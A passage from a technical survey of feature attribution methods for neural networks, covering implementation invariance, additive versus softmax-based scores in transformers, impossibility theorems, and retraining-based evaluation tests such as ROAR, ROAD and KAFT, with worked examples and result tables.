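$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner sums differ only when $x_1<1$, and then both networks output zero, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. At the input $(3,1)$ both output 1.

In $f$, the final sum is $3-1-1$. If LRP divides the output's relevance of 1 between the two inputs only, in proportion to their contributions of 3 and −1, they receive 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the constant has already been subtracted inside the first ReLU, so the final sum is $2-1$ and the same rule gives 2 and −1. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes back differences from a baseline, gives the same two pairs of values when the baseline is $(0,0)$.

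| Method | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, inputs share all the relevance | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, constant keeps its share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

The last row shows that LRP's failure on this example depends on how it treats constants. But LRP can also fail without constants. For example, AttnLRP gives different scores to the two linear attention programs that compute the same function.

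Gradients satisfy the principle because a derivative depends only on the function, not on the internal steps the network takes to compute it. Integrated gradients satisfies it for the same reason. Occlusion and Shapley values satisfy it because they use only inputs and outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Attention rollout doesn't satisfy it. If every token had the same value vector, changing the attention weights would change rollout's scores but not the output.

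The principle applies only to networks whose outputs agree on *every* input, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients must work as well on a transformer as on a convolutional network. Two architectures trained on the same photographs will disagree about some ordinary photographs, and probably about many of the darkened versions between a black baseline and the real image.

Implementation invariance also doesn't make an attribution right, since a method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it. An invariant method can still suit some functions better than others. If one architecture tends to learn functions that flatten out more, the plain gradient will miss more features on it, even though the gradient is implementation invariant.

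Adding more axioms narrows the choice of method. Sundararajan and colleagues also require that scores add up to the change in output, that a feature with no effect gets zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores. Only path methods, which collect gradients along a path from baseline to input, always satisfy these axioms and implementation invariance. Integrated gradients is the only single-path method that also treats interchangeable features alike. As Sarpong and Commey point out, such results are theorems about the method, so they hold on any architecture. The properties therefore carry over to a new network, but they may not make the scores useful there.

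### Additive scores and softmax attention

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, tried to prove that a common kind of score doesn't fit the functions that transformers compute. An additive model gives each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and sums the weights:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

Here $F$ is the log odds, the difference between the logits of two classes. LIME explicitly uses an additive model, fitting a small linear model to the network's outputs around one input. Users of SHAP (a family of Shapley value estimates) or LRP often read the scores as additive too, expecting the output to fall by a token's score when they remove that token.

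Suppose an additive model gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5 in every position, with $b=0$. One "perfect" scores 1.5, two score 3 and three score 4.5. In a softmax-weighted average where "perfect" has the value 1.5, a single copy gets all the attention weight, so the average is 1.5. Two copies get half each, so the average is still $\tfrac12\cdot1.5+\tfrac12\cdot1.5=1.5$, and three copies also give 1.5.

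The proof generalizes this example. In a sequence made only of copies of one token, every value vector is the same, so attention returns that vector however long the sequence is. The rest of the layer then receives the same input and gives the same output. The next layer also starts with identical tokens, so the argument holds for any number of layers and attention heads.

The theorem assumes that the transformer has no positional embeddings (the numbers that encode each token's position), that it accepts sequences of at least two tokens, and that the additive model gives some token a non-zero weight at position 2 or later. Under these conditions, no setting of the transformer's weights reproduces the additive model on all sequences. The transformer can reproduce only additive models that are constant or depend on the first token alone.

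Most real language models have positional information. Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes little practical difference, because the network would have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, and there are far more sequences than a layer of BERT's size could store. Their argument isn't a proof, and it seems too pessimistic, because a network with access to the length $n$ only has to multiply the average by $n$, which doesn't require storing each sequence separately.

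The class token, which Leemann and colleagues treat as an ordinary token, is another gap. BERT puts one at the start of every input, so the model never receives a sequence of identical tokens. If the class token has value 0 and gets as much attention as each other token, one copy of a token with value 3 gives an output of 1.5, two copies give 2 and three give 2.25. The output therefore depends on the number of copies, and later layers could in principle recover the sum.

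For real models, the experiments matter more than the theorem. Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, so that the true log odds were exactly additive. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 (language models from 2018 and 2019) on these texts, with positional embeddings, and then fed in the word "perfect" repeated many times. A simple fully connected network's output rose roughly linearly with the number of repetitions, as it should, while the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant. "Perfect" made up one word in twenty in the training texts, so long runs of it would hardly ever occur there, and part of the failure could come from distribution shift.

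They proposed a replacement for the additive model, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM). It gives each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(t_j)}}$$

A token's value is the output the model would give for that token alone, and its importance $s$ determines how much that value counts relative to those of other tokens. Adding the same number to every $s$ doesn't change the output, so SLALOM fixes their sum.

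A four-layer BERT model scored both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" at 2.5, "worst" at −2.6, and "worst worst" at −2.5. To match these scores, an additive model must assign 0 to "perfect" and 0.1 to "worst" in second position. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", which BERT scored at 0.0. SLALOM, with a value of 2.5 for "perfect", −2.6 for "worst", and equal importances, predicts −0.05.

On fresh texts like those used in training, SLALOM also fitted the transformers' outputs better than a linear model in all twelve combinations of model and depth. The reduction in squared error ranged from 11% on a two-layer GPT-2 to 72% on a one-layer BERT. This comparison is better evidence of a mismatch than the example that repeats "perfect", because it doesn't depend on odd inputs.

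The theorem doesn't rule out using LIME or SHAP on transformers. It concerns one set of weights that must work for all sequences, whereas these methods compute new scores for every input. A local additive summary can still be wrong, but less severely. Suppose three tokens have values 3, 0 and 0 and equal importance, so the output is their average, 1. Removing one zero-value token raises the output to 1.5. An additive summary based on single removals predicts an output of 2 if both zero-value tokens are removed, but the real output is 3. The summary gets the size of the change wrong but correctly shows that the first token raises the output and the others lower it.

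An additive summary can therefore be useful for a function that isn't additive, much as an average is useful for data that vary. Leemann and colleagues' results fit this. When they removed up to ten tokens and used each method to predict the change in output, SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, AttnLRP. Another test used the scores only to rank tokens. They added the highest-scored tokens first and measured how quickly the prediction recovered. SHAP did as well as SLALOM, at 0.032 on average (lower is better), while AttnLRP got 0.041, LIME 0.094 and integrated gradients 0.502. On that test, the choice among additive methods mattered far more than switching from additive scores to SLALOM.

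Leemann and colleagues also found that SHAP couldn't recover the true weight of 1.5 from transformers trained on the additive texts. Because the output stays almost constant as copies are added, SHAP divides the same total among more of them, and each copy's score shrinks. These scores may describe the transformer well, since it had failed to learn the rule. Missing the true weight is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to learn about the data through the model, but less so for someone who wants to know what the model does.

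The mismatch also occurs in other architectures. A convolutional network can represent an additive function, but one that recognises objects surely doesn't. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that additive scores can't model certain very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whatever network computes them, and suggests scoring groups of features together instead. A theorem about what transformers cannot represent doesn't show that additive scores suit them *worse* than other networks. That would require comparing the functions that trained networks of each kind compute.

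Leemann and colleagues recommend their method, SLALOM, only for models known to have attention-like steps, and call it unsuitable for models that have learned a linear relationship. They also tested it on restaurant reviews in which people had marked the relevant words. On Mamba, which has no attention, SLALOM's importance scores picked out those words slightly worse than chance (0.44, where chance is 0.5), compared with 0.71 on BLOOM, a transformer with 7 billion parameters. The argument for restriction would lead one to expect this drop, though agreement with people isn't the same as faithfulness.

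### What completeness and linearity cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a method's axioms let a user predict how a model behaves near an input. A doctor might want to know whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray, or a loan applicant whether a higher income would help. (Finding a change that would improve the result is called algorithmic recourse.)

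They consider methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method gives scores that add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a method that is linear in their sense gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

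With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(x)-f(x')$. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. One model is $f(x)=x/2$, which rises from 0 to 1. Another rises from 0 to 2 at $x=1$, then falls to 1 at $x=2$. Every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase at the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so a user who sees only the score can't tell which model they have.

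Linearity extends this to models with many features, because near the input the model may depend on one feature alone. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. Changing the function further away, between the input and the baseline, is enough to produce the score. The result requires that the baseline put some weight outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the class of models be rich enough to join any local behaviour to simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

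They state the consequence as a limit on tests. Suppose a user decides from a feature's score whether the output rises or falls with it. Specificity is the chance of rightly answering "rises", and sensitivity the chance of rightly answering "falls", each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so it already reaches this limit.

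The theorem rules out a guarantee for all models in the class by considering the least favourable one, but the networks that people train might be much easier. So Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple functions $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve and under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

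They also tested the methods on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. Integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing almost everywhere, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at predicting whether the output reacted to the feature at all. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data such as credit applications. On three sets of small images, no method clearly beat guessing. The image tests were hard because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel barely affects a classifier's output.

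The image models were standard convolutional networks. These methods did badly on that long-established architecture, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a guarantee there, so limiting a method to convolutional networks doesn't narrow the class of models nearly enough. Allowing only linear models would be restrictive enough, but few people need help with those. Requiring that the output never change faster than some fixed rate doesn't solve the problem for complete and linear methods either.

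Narrowing the question works better than narrowing the architecture. For a small enough change in one feature, the gradient reliably separates models that react from those that don't, on any architecture, as long as the gradient exists. For larger changes, a user can simply run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give the number of runs needed if the output changes no faster than a known rate $L$. With $n$ random changes of size up to $\delta$ in one feature, the chance of detecting an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ is

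$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

For $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten features that may act together, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs, and this grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct testing needs no theory about convolutions or attention, but it is practical only for small questions.

The theorem also doesn't show that complete methods fail for every purpose. In the example above, the score of 1 correctly describes what happens in both models if the feature returns to its baseline value of 0, which is closer to what a deletion test measures. The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, but small changes may have no meaning for tokens that are either present or absent. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem, that no method can satisfy a small set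 of reasonable demands, is therefore too broad.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no feature ranking can meet three requirements at once, two of which are faithfulness and stability. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which means that equally good models exist that rely on different features. A faithful ranking must differ between two such models, even if they have the same architecture.

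### A counterexample in a linear model

The argument for restriction assumes that a method was sound on the networks it was developed for. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) challenged this assumption in *Learning how to explain neural networks* using a linear model, the simplest network. They argued that a method for deep networks should at least explain a linear model correctly, and that several well-known methods do not.

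Their data have two features. The first contains the quantity $y$ that the model has to find, plus a disturbance $\epsilon$, and the second contains only the disturbance:

$$x=y\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\epsilon\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

They call the first part the signal and the second the distractor. The best linear model has weights $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second feature from the first cancels the disturbance and leaves $y$.

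Take $y=1$ and $\epsilon=2$, so the input is $(3,2)$ and the output is 1. The gradient is $(1,-1)$, and guided backpropagation gives the same result in a linear model. Gradient times input and the basic LRP rule both give $(3,-2)$. But all the information about $y$ is in the first feature, so Kindermans and colleagues regard $(1,0)$ as the right attribution.

The weights mostly reflect the distractor. If the distractor entered the second feature twice as strongly, the best weights would be $(1,-0.5)$, although the signal would be unchanged. No method that uses only the weights can find the signal, so Kindermans and colleagues estimate it from data. PatternAttribution measures how each input to a unit varies with the unit's output. If the distractor is independent of $y$, only the first feature in the example varies with $y$, so the method recovers $(1,0)$.

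Whether $(3,-2)$ is a mistake depends on whether the scores should describe how the model uses its features or where the information lies in the data. The model does use the second feature, since setting it to zero raises the output from 1 to 3. A score of −2 is therefore accurate by the usual meaning of faithfulness, while $(1,0)$ describes where the information lies. Bilodeau and colleagues are concerned with how the model uses its features when they treat linear models as the case that most methods get right. A doctor looking for signs of disease in a scan may well want to know where the information lies, and could easily take the second feature as evidence against the disease when it only corrects for noise.

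An attribution method can fail on a transformer for reasons unrelated to attention. A method that can't separate signal from distractor in a single linear layer has the same weakness in every architecture built from such layers.

### Faithfulness over a stated set of models

Claims that a method "works" rarely name the models they cover. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, give a definition that requires it. Let $\mathcal F$ be a set of models, $A(f)$ the method's attributions for model $f$, and $M$ a measure of their faithfulness. The method is faithful over $\mathcal F$ at threshold $\gamma$ if

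$$M\big(A(f),f\big)\ge\gamma\quad\text{for every } f \text{ in } \mathcal F$$

(The full definition also fixes a dataset.) One model below the threshold refutes the claim that a method is faithful over a set of models, but passing on any number of tested models doesn't prove it for the rest. As the weak form of the argument holds, success on a hundred convolutional networks doesn't prove the claim for a set that includes transformers. It doesn't prove the claim for all convolutional networks either. One failure on a transformer shows only that the method isn't faithful over any set containing that model, and the method may still be faithful on other transformers. This gives little support for banning the method on an entire architecture.

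The definition also needs a trustworthy $M$, which requires knowing what a network uses. Building a dataset with known evidence isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels were meant to depend on objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy without using the central objects. An attribution that left them out would have been right about the network but would have scored lower when compared with the intended evidence.

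The weights are therefore set by hand. The main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters and finds the most common of several known colours in an image. For each colour, three small detectors check the red, green and blue values and give 1 for an exact match. The network adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, which leaves 1 only if all three match. Further convolutional layers count the matching pixels of each colour, and these counts are the logits. Every pixel of a known colour matters equally, so the right attribution is known in advance.

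DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the right pixels in this network, but it gave some of them positive scores and others negative ones, even when the pixels were adjacent and similar in colour. By the definition above, this counts against any claim that its signed scores are faithful on all convolutional networks.

It is less clear how far such a failure generalizes to ordinary networks. The detectors respond to one exact value and drop to zero one step to either side, so the output has a sharp peak at every matching pixel, where the gradient is undefined. Trained networks are unlikely to have such peaks. Zhang and colleagues accept that judging methods only on designed networks could be biased, and offer theirs as a sanity check.

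Zhang and colleagues also made the network sensitive to distribution shift. If a pixel's colour is neither a known colour nor the background colour, extra channels switch on and disturb the counts at random. Deletion tests can trigger these channels by filling in an unfamiliar colour, and the researchers found such tests unreliable in this network.

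## Removing features and retraining as a test

A deletion test on a fixed model can't separate the effect of lost evidence from that of distribution shift. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the shift can affect accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with an average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New ResNet-50 models trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence was therefore still in the images, and the old model failed mainly because it had never seen images like these.

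### The procedure and its first results

Remove and retrain (ROAR) builds on that observation:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Compute an attribution for every training image and every test image.
3. In each image, replace the highest-scored share of the pixels with the average colour.
4. Train a new classifier, with the same architecture and fresh random weights, on the altered training images. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
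5. Do this for several shares, and compare the results with random removal.

If the scores picked out the important pixels, the new classifier should do badly, so low accuracy counts in the attribution method's favour.

ROAR tests an attribution and does not produce one, because the scores are complete after step 2.

Hooker and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet, on Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and on Birdsnap (bird species). They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels and averaged five new ResNet-50 models for every altered dataset. Accuracy in percent with 90% removed was:

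| How the removed pixels were chosen | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| At random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

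The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, and worse than a filter that marks the edges in a photograph without using the model. Hooker and colleagues say this holds at every removal level, but in their figures guided backpropagation does slightly better than random removal when only 10% of the pixels are removed.

Plain SmoothGrad was no better, but two variants of it were far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. The table shows both for the plain gradient, with 15 copies. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels, but left the reason to future work.

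### Redundant features

Suppose an image has three pixels and the label is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. The first two pixels always equal the label, and the third is noise. If the model uses only the first pixel, a faithful attribution gives that pixel all the credit. ROAR then removes that pixel and retrains the model, which still classifies every image correctly by using the second pixel. Accuracy after retraining would also be perfect if the attribution had wrongly credited the noise pixel and ROAR had removed that instead.

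Hooker and colleagues reply that this is why they test several removal levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is removed. They showed such a drop on artificial data with 16 features, four of which contained information about the label. When they removed features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first, the retrained model's accuracy stayed flat until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

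The reply helps only if the attribution ranks all the copies highly. In the three-pixel example, the model ignores the second pixel, so a faithful attribution gives it the same zero score as the noise pixel, and which of the two is removed next is random. For very simple models that ignore some of their inputs, Hooker and colleagues advise recomputing the scores after each retraining, as a later variant called Recursive ROAR does, but they thought deep networks didn't need this.

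### The retrained model is a different model

*GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of newly trained models, so it indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which features one particular model used. Hooker and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that if accuracy drops further than it does with random removal, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. That is plausible when both models have the same architecture and learn the same task, but the argument does not cover cases where accuracy stays high.

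Their artificial data show how much the original and retrained models can differ. All 16 features contained a shared disturbance, and only four also contained the signal. The best linear model uses the other 12 to cancel the disturbance, as the second feature did in the example by Kindermans and colleagues, so deleting them without retraining quickly hurt the model's performance. Hooker and colleagues count this as an error of the ordinary deletion test, because the 12 features contain no information about the label. But the original model did rely on them, whereas a retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the remaining four. On these data, the ordinary test therefore describes the model better than ROAR does, although ROAR is the better description of the data.

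A drop in accuracy can also mislead. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two features that are independent coin tosses, where the label equals the first. One attribution method marks whichever feature the model uses, while another always marks the first. ROAR ranks the second method higher because deleting the first feature removes all the information about the label, even though the attribution contains no information about the model. The example is extreme, since a model that used the second feature would only be guessing the label. But with real photographs, a method that always marked the main object could score well for the same reason.

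### When the removed pixels give away the class

If the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a good attribution covers the object. ROAR therefore cuts a hole on the left of every "left" image and on the right of every "right" image. The retrained model can predict the class from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays at 100% and ROAR gives a correct attribution the worst possible score.

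Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third subtracts any information the mask would add once the altered image is known. In the left-or-right task, the mask reveals the class completely, which is one bit if the two classes are equally common. The first term is zero because the remaining pixels add nothing, and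 the third is zero because the mask is visible in the altered image. The total is $0+1-0=1$ bit, which comes entirely from the mask.

The leak is large on real images. Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. When the masks came from one variant of integrated gradients, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

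Their remedy is to fill in the removed pixels so that the changes are hard to see. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each of the four direct ones and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the new value is $4\cdot\tfrac16\cdot0.6+4\cdot\tfrac1{12}\cdot0.3=0.5$. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, solving a system of linear equations gives all the values together. Adding a little random noise then stops a model from recognising the averages.

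This changed how well different versions of the test agreed. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods in each version and computed the correlations between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Rankings compared | One fixed colour | Average of neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest scores removed first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
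| Highest scores removed first and lowest first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Remove and debias (ROAD) skips retraining, because retraining hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods once the removed features were filled in well. ROAD took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

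This is good evidence that the choice of filling matters more than retraining, at least for ranking methods on small images. But the test covered a narrow range of methods, since all eight were versions of either integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Agreement between tests also doesn't show that they are right, because two tests with the same bias will agree.

### Smooth maps do better

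Grad-CAM wasn't in the original comparison, but it did well in later ones. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network and on Birdsnap with ResNet-50. On both datasets, Grad-CAM and two methods of their own clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Their basic method, PruneGrad, switches off the neurons that contribute least to one prediction and then takes the gradient. Of their two methods, only the version for intermediate layers, which produces smoother maps, beat Grad-CAM.

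*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy after retraining didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Four other methods found pixels that mattered: Grad-CAM, extremal perturbations (which searches for a small, smooth region that preserves the output), an information-based method called IBA, and the paper's own InputIBA.

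Both papers suggest that smooth maps probably do better on this test because they cover the whole object. A grainy map leaves bits of the object visible between the deleted pixels, and a new model can learn from them. The InputIBA paper reports that smoothing InputIBA's maps made its result similar to Grad-CAM's.

Song and colleagues tested this more widely. They blurred the maps from a range of methods with two standard filters and repeated the test on three image datasets. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and in 76 with the other. ROAD was no more resistant to blurring, which improved its result in 76 and 78 comparisons. The filters use only the finished map, so they can't add information about the model.

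That alone doesn't show that the test is at fault. Blurring can cancel noise, and a less noisy map may rank the pixels better. Their comparison of two kinds of random removal is harder to explain away. On CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, they removed either scattered pixels or one solid rectangle, both placed at random:

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
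| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither kind of removal used the model, so a method that removes solid areas has a large advantage over removing scattered random pixels, even if it identifies nothing important. Part of the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which remove whole objects, probably comes from this advantage. A fair control for a smooth map would be an equally smooth random one. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's roughness alongside its ROAR result, since roughness alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

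### Negative scores

Surprisingly, integrated gradients does worse than chance. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace this mainly to negative scores. ROAR deletes pixels from the highest score downward, so pixels with the most negative scores go last, even though they can be very informative.

Suppose stripes appear in 80 photographs of tigers and 20 photographs of cats. The classifier treats stripes as evidence for "tiger", so they score positively in the tiger photographs and negatively in the cat photographs. ROAR deletes the stripes from the tigers and leaves them on the cats. Only cats have stripes in the altered dataset, so a new model can learn that stripes always mean "cat", even though only 20 of the 100 striped photographs originally showed cats.

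Cai and colleagues offer a proof, based on an approximation, that the information in such shared features rises. The effect depends on how common the feature is. If only one cat in a hundred had stripes, stripes would do little to help a new model identify photographs of cats.

Pixels that support the right class can also get negative scores if the attribution explains a probability instead of a logit. Suppose the logits without some feature are 3 for "cat" and 1 for "tiger", which gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. The feature adds 1 to the cat logit and 2 to the tiger logit. The probability of "cat" falls to 0.73, so the feature gets a negative score for "cat" even though it raised the cat logit.

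The original ROAR experiments contain strong evidence for this account. Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse procedure, in which they kept the highest-scored pixels and replaced the rest. Keeping the top 10% and removing the top 90% both leave a tenth of the image, so the results are directly comparable:

| The 10% of pixels left in the image | Accuracy, Birdsnap | Accuracy, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
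| Random | 37.2% | 63.6% |
| Highest by integrated gradients | 62.6% | 70.4% |
| Lowest by integrated gradients | 60.3% | 68.2% |
| Highest by SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.3% | 63.3% |
| Lowest by SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest and those it ranks lowest are both far more informative than random pixels, which would not happen if the method were no better than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared has no negative scores, so its lowest scores mark pixels as irrelevant.

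One remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. When Hooker and colleagues tried this, the three basic methods did slightly better than random removal. Negative scores can therefore explain why these methods did worse than random removal before, but not the much larger gap between them and SmoothGrad-Squared.

### Keeping the top features instead

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top features, a test they call keep and retrain. They argue that an attribution scores well on ROAR only if it finds everything in the image that could help predict the class. But an attribution describes what one model used, and a model may ignore plenty of useful evidence. Keep and retrain requires only that the selected features are enough for a good prediction, so an attribution loses nothing by leaving out an informative pixel that the model never used.

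In the three-pixel example, keeping the first pixel gives 100% accuracy, so the faithful attribution now passes. The attribution that chose noise gets 50%. However, an attribution that wrongly chose the second pixel would also pass. Keep and retrain therefore handles unused evidence but doesn't show which of two copies the model relied on.

Hooker and colleagues dismissed the reverse test because it separated the methods poorly. Cai and colleagues reply that the wide spread under ROAR came from mixing signed scores, which are affected by the leak, with unsigned scores, which aren't. On Birdsnap, the reverse test separates integrated gradients from random pixels by 25 points.

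Keeping pixels may also have a shape bias. With 10% of each ImageNet photograph kept, VarGrad on the plain gradient reached only 53.4% accuracy, well below random pixels, even though it did best on ImageNet under ROAR. A likely reason is that scattered pixels give a rough picture of the whole scene, while a solid patch shows only part of it. Keeping would then favour grainy maps, much as removing favours smooth ones. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks differ on which method is most faithful, and the choice between keeping and removing is enough to produce such a difference.

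### Fine-tuning only the classification head

ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Khakzar and colleagues compared 8 methods at 5 removal levels and trained each combination 3 times, which is 120 trainings for one dataset. They left out ImageNet for that reason. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, including those for the reverse test, and trained five models on each, for 2,700 models in all. Besides the retraining, ROAR needs an attribution for every training image.

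Cai and colleagues instead fine-tune the explained model on images that contain only the top features, a test they call keep and fine-tune (KAFT). A faster version, KAFT-C, freezes the backbone and fine-tunes only the classification head. With 10% of the training images and 10% of the epochs (passes through the training images), KAFT-C processes $0.1\times0.1=1\%$ as many images in total as the original training, which explains the 100-fold speed-up they report. In their smaller experiments, KAFT-C ran for 10 epochs and the original trainings took 30, 80 or 300, so the same calculation gives 30, 80 and 300 times fewer images.

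Freezing the backbone also ties the test more closely to the model being explained. If the backbone in the three-pixel example passes on only the first pixel, keeping only the second gives the head no information about the label, and accuracy stays at 50%. KAFT-C can therefore detect an attribution that highlights the wrong copy, which neither ROAR nor keep and retrain can do.

The price is that part of the distribution shift comes back, because the frozen backbone has never processed damaged images. With a random 10% of the pixels left, ResNet-50 reaches 13.0% on ImageNet under KAFT-C, compared with about 63.5% after full retraining. (Other researchers fine-tune the model on masked images before they explain it.)

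Cai and colleagues compared the tests on three small datasets, with five repetitions. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the pixels left, the accuracies were:

| Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove top, retrain (lower is better) | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| Keep top, retrain (higher is better) | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| Keep top, fine-tune the whole model | 42.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
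| Keep top, fine-tune the head | 19.1% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 31.6% |

All three methods again look worse than chance when pixels are removed, and integrated gradients ranks first when pixels are kept. For the gradient and SmoothGrad, the lowest-scored pixels were slightly more useful than the highest-scored ones, so the sign of their scores seems to mean little here.

Keeping gave the same order on the other two datasets. Cai and colleagues present this as support for their tests, since they expected integrated gradients to win on theoretical grounds. That reasoning is partly circular, because if researchers pick a test for confirming the expected winner, its results aren't independent evidence for that winner. They also fill the removed pixels with the same baseline value that integrated gradients uses, which may favour that method. The point about negative scores doesn't depend on any of this.

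### Integrated gradients on ResNet-50 and Swin

The cheaper test made it practical to compare two architectures on ImageNet. Cai and colleagues applied KAFT-C to pretrained versions of ResNet-50 and of Swin-T, a small Swin transformer. They added three methods to the comparison. One was gradient times input. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, and smoothed integrated gradients adds noise to the points along the path. With the top half of the pixels kept, the results were:

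| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, Swin-T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 38.1% | 45.4% |
| Gradient | 32.4% | 43.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 31.9% | 42.0% |
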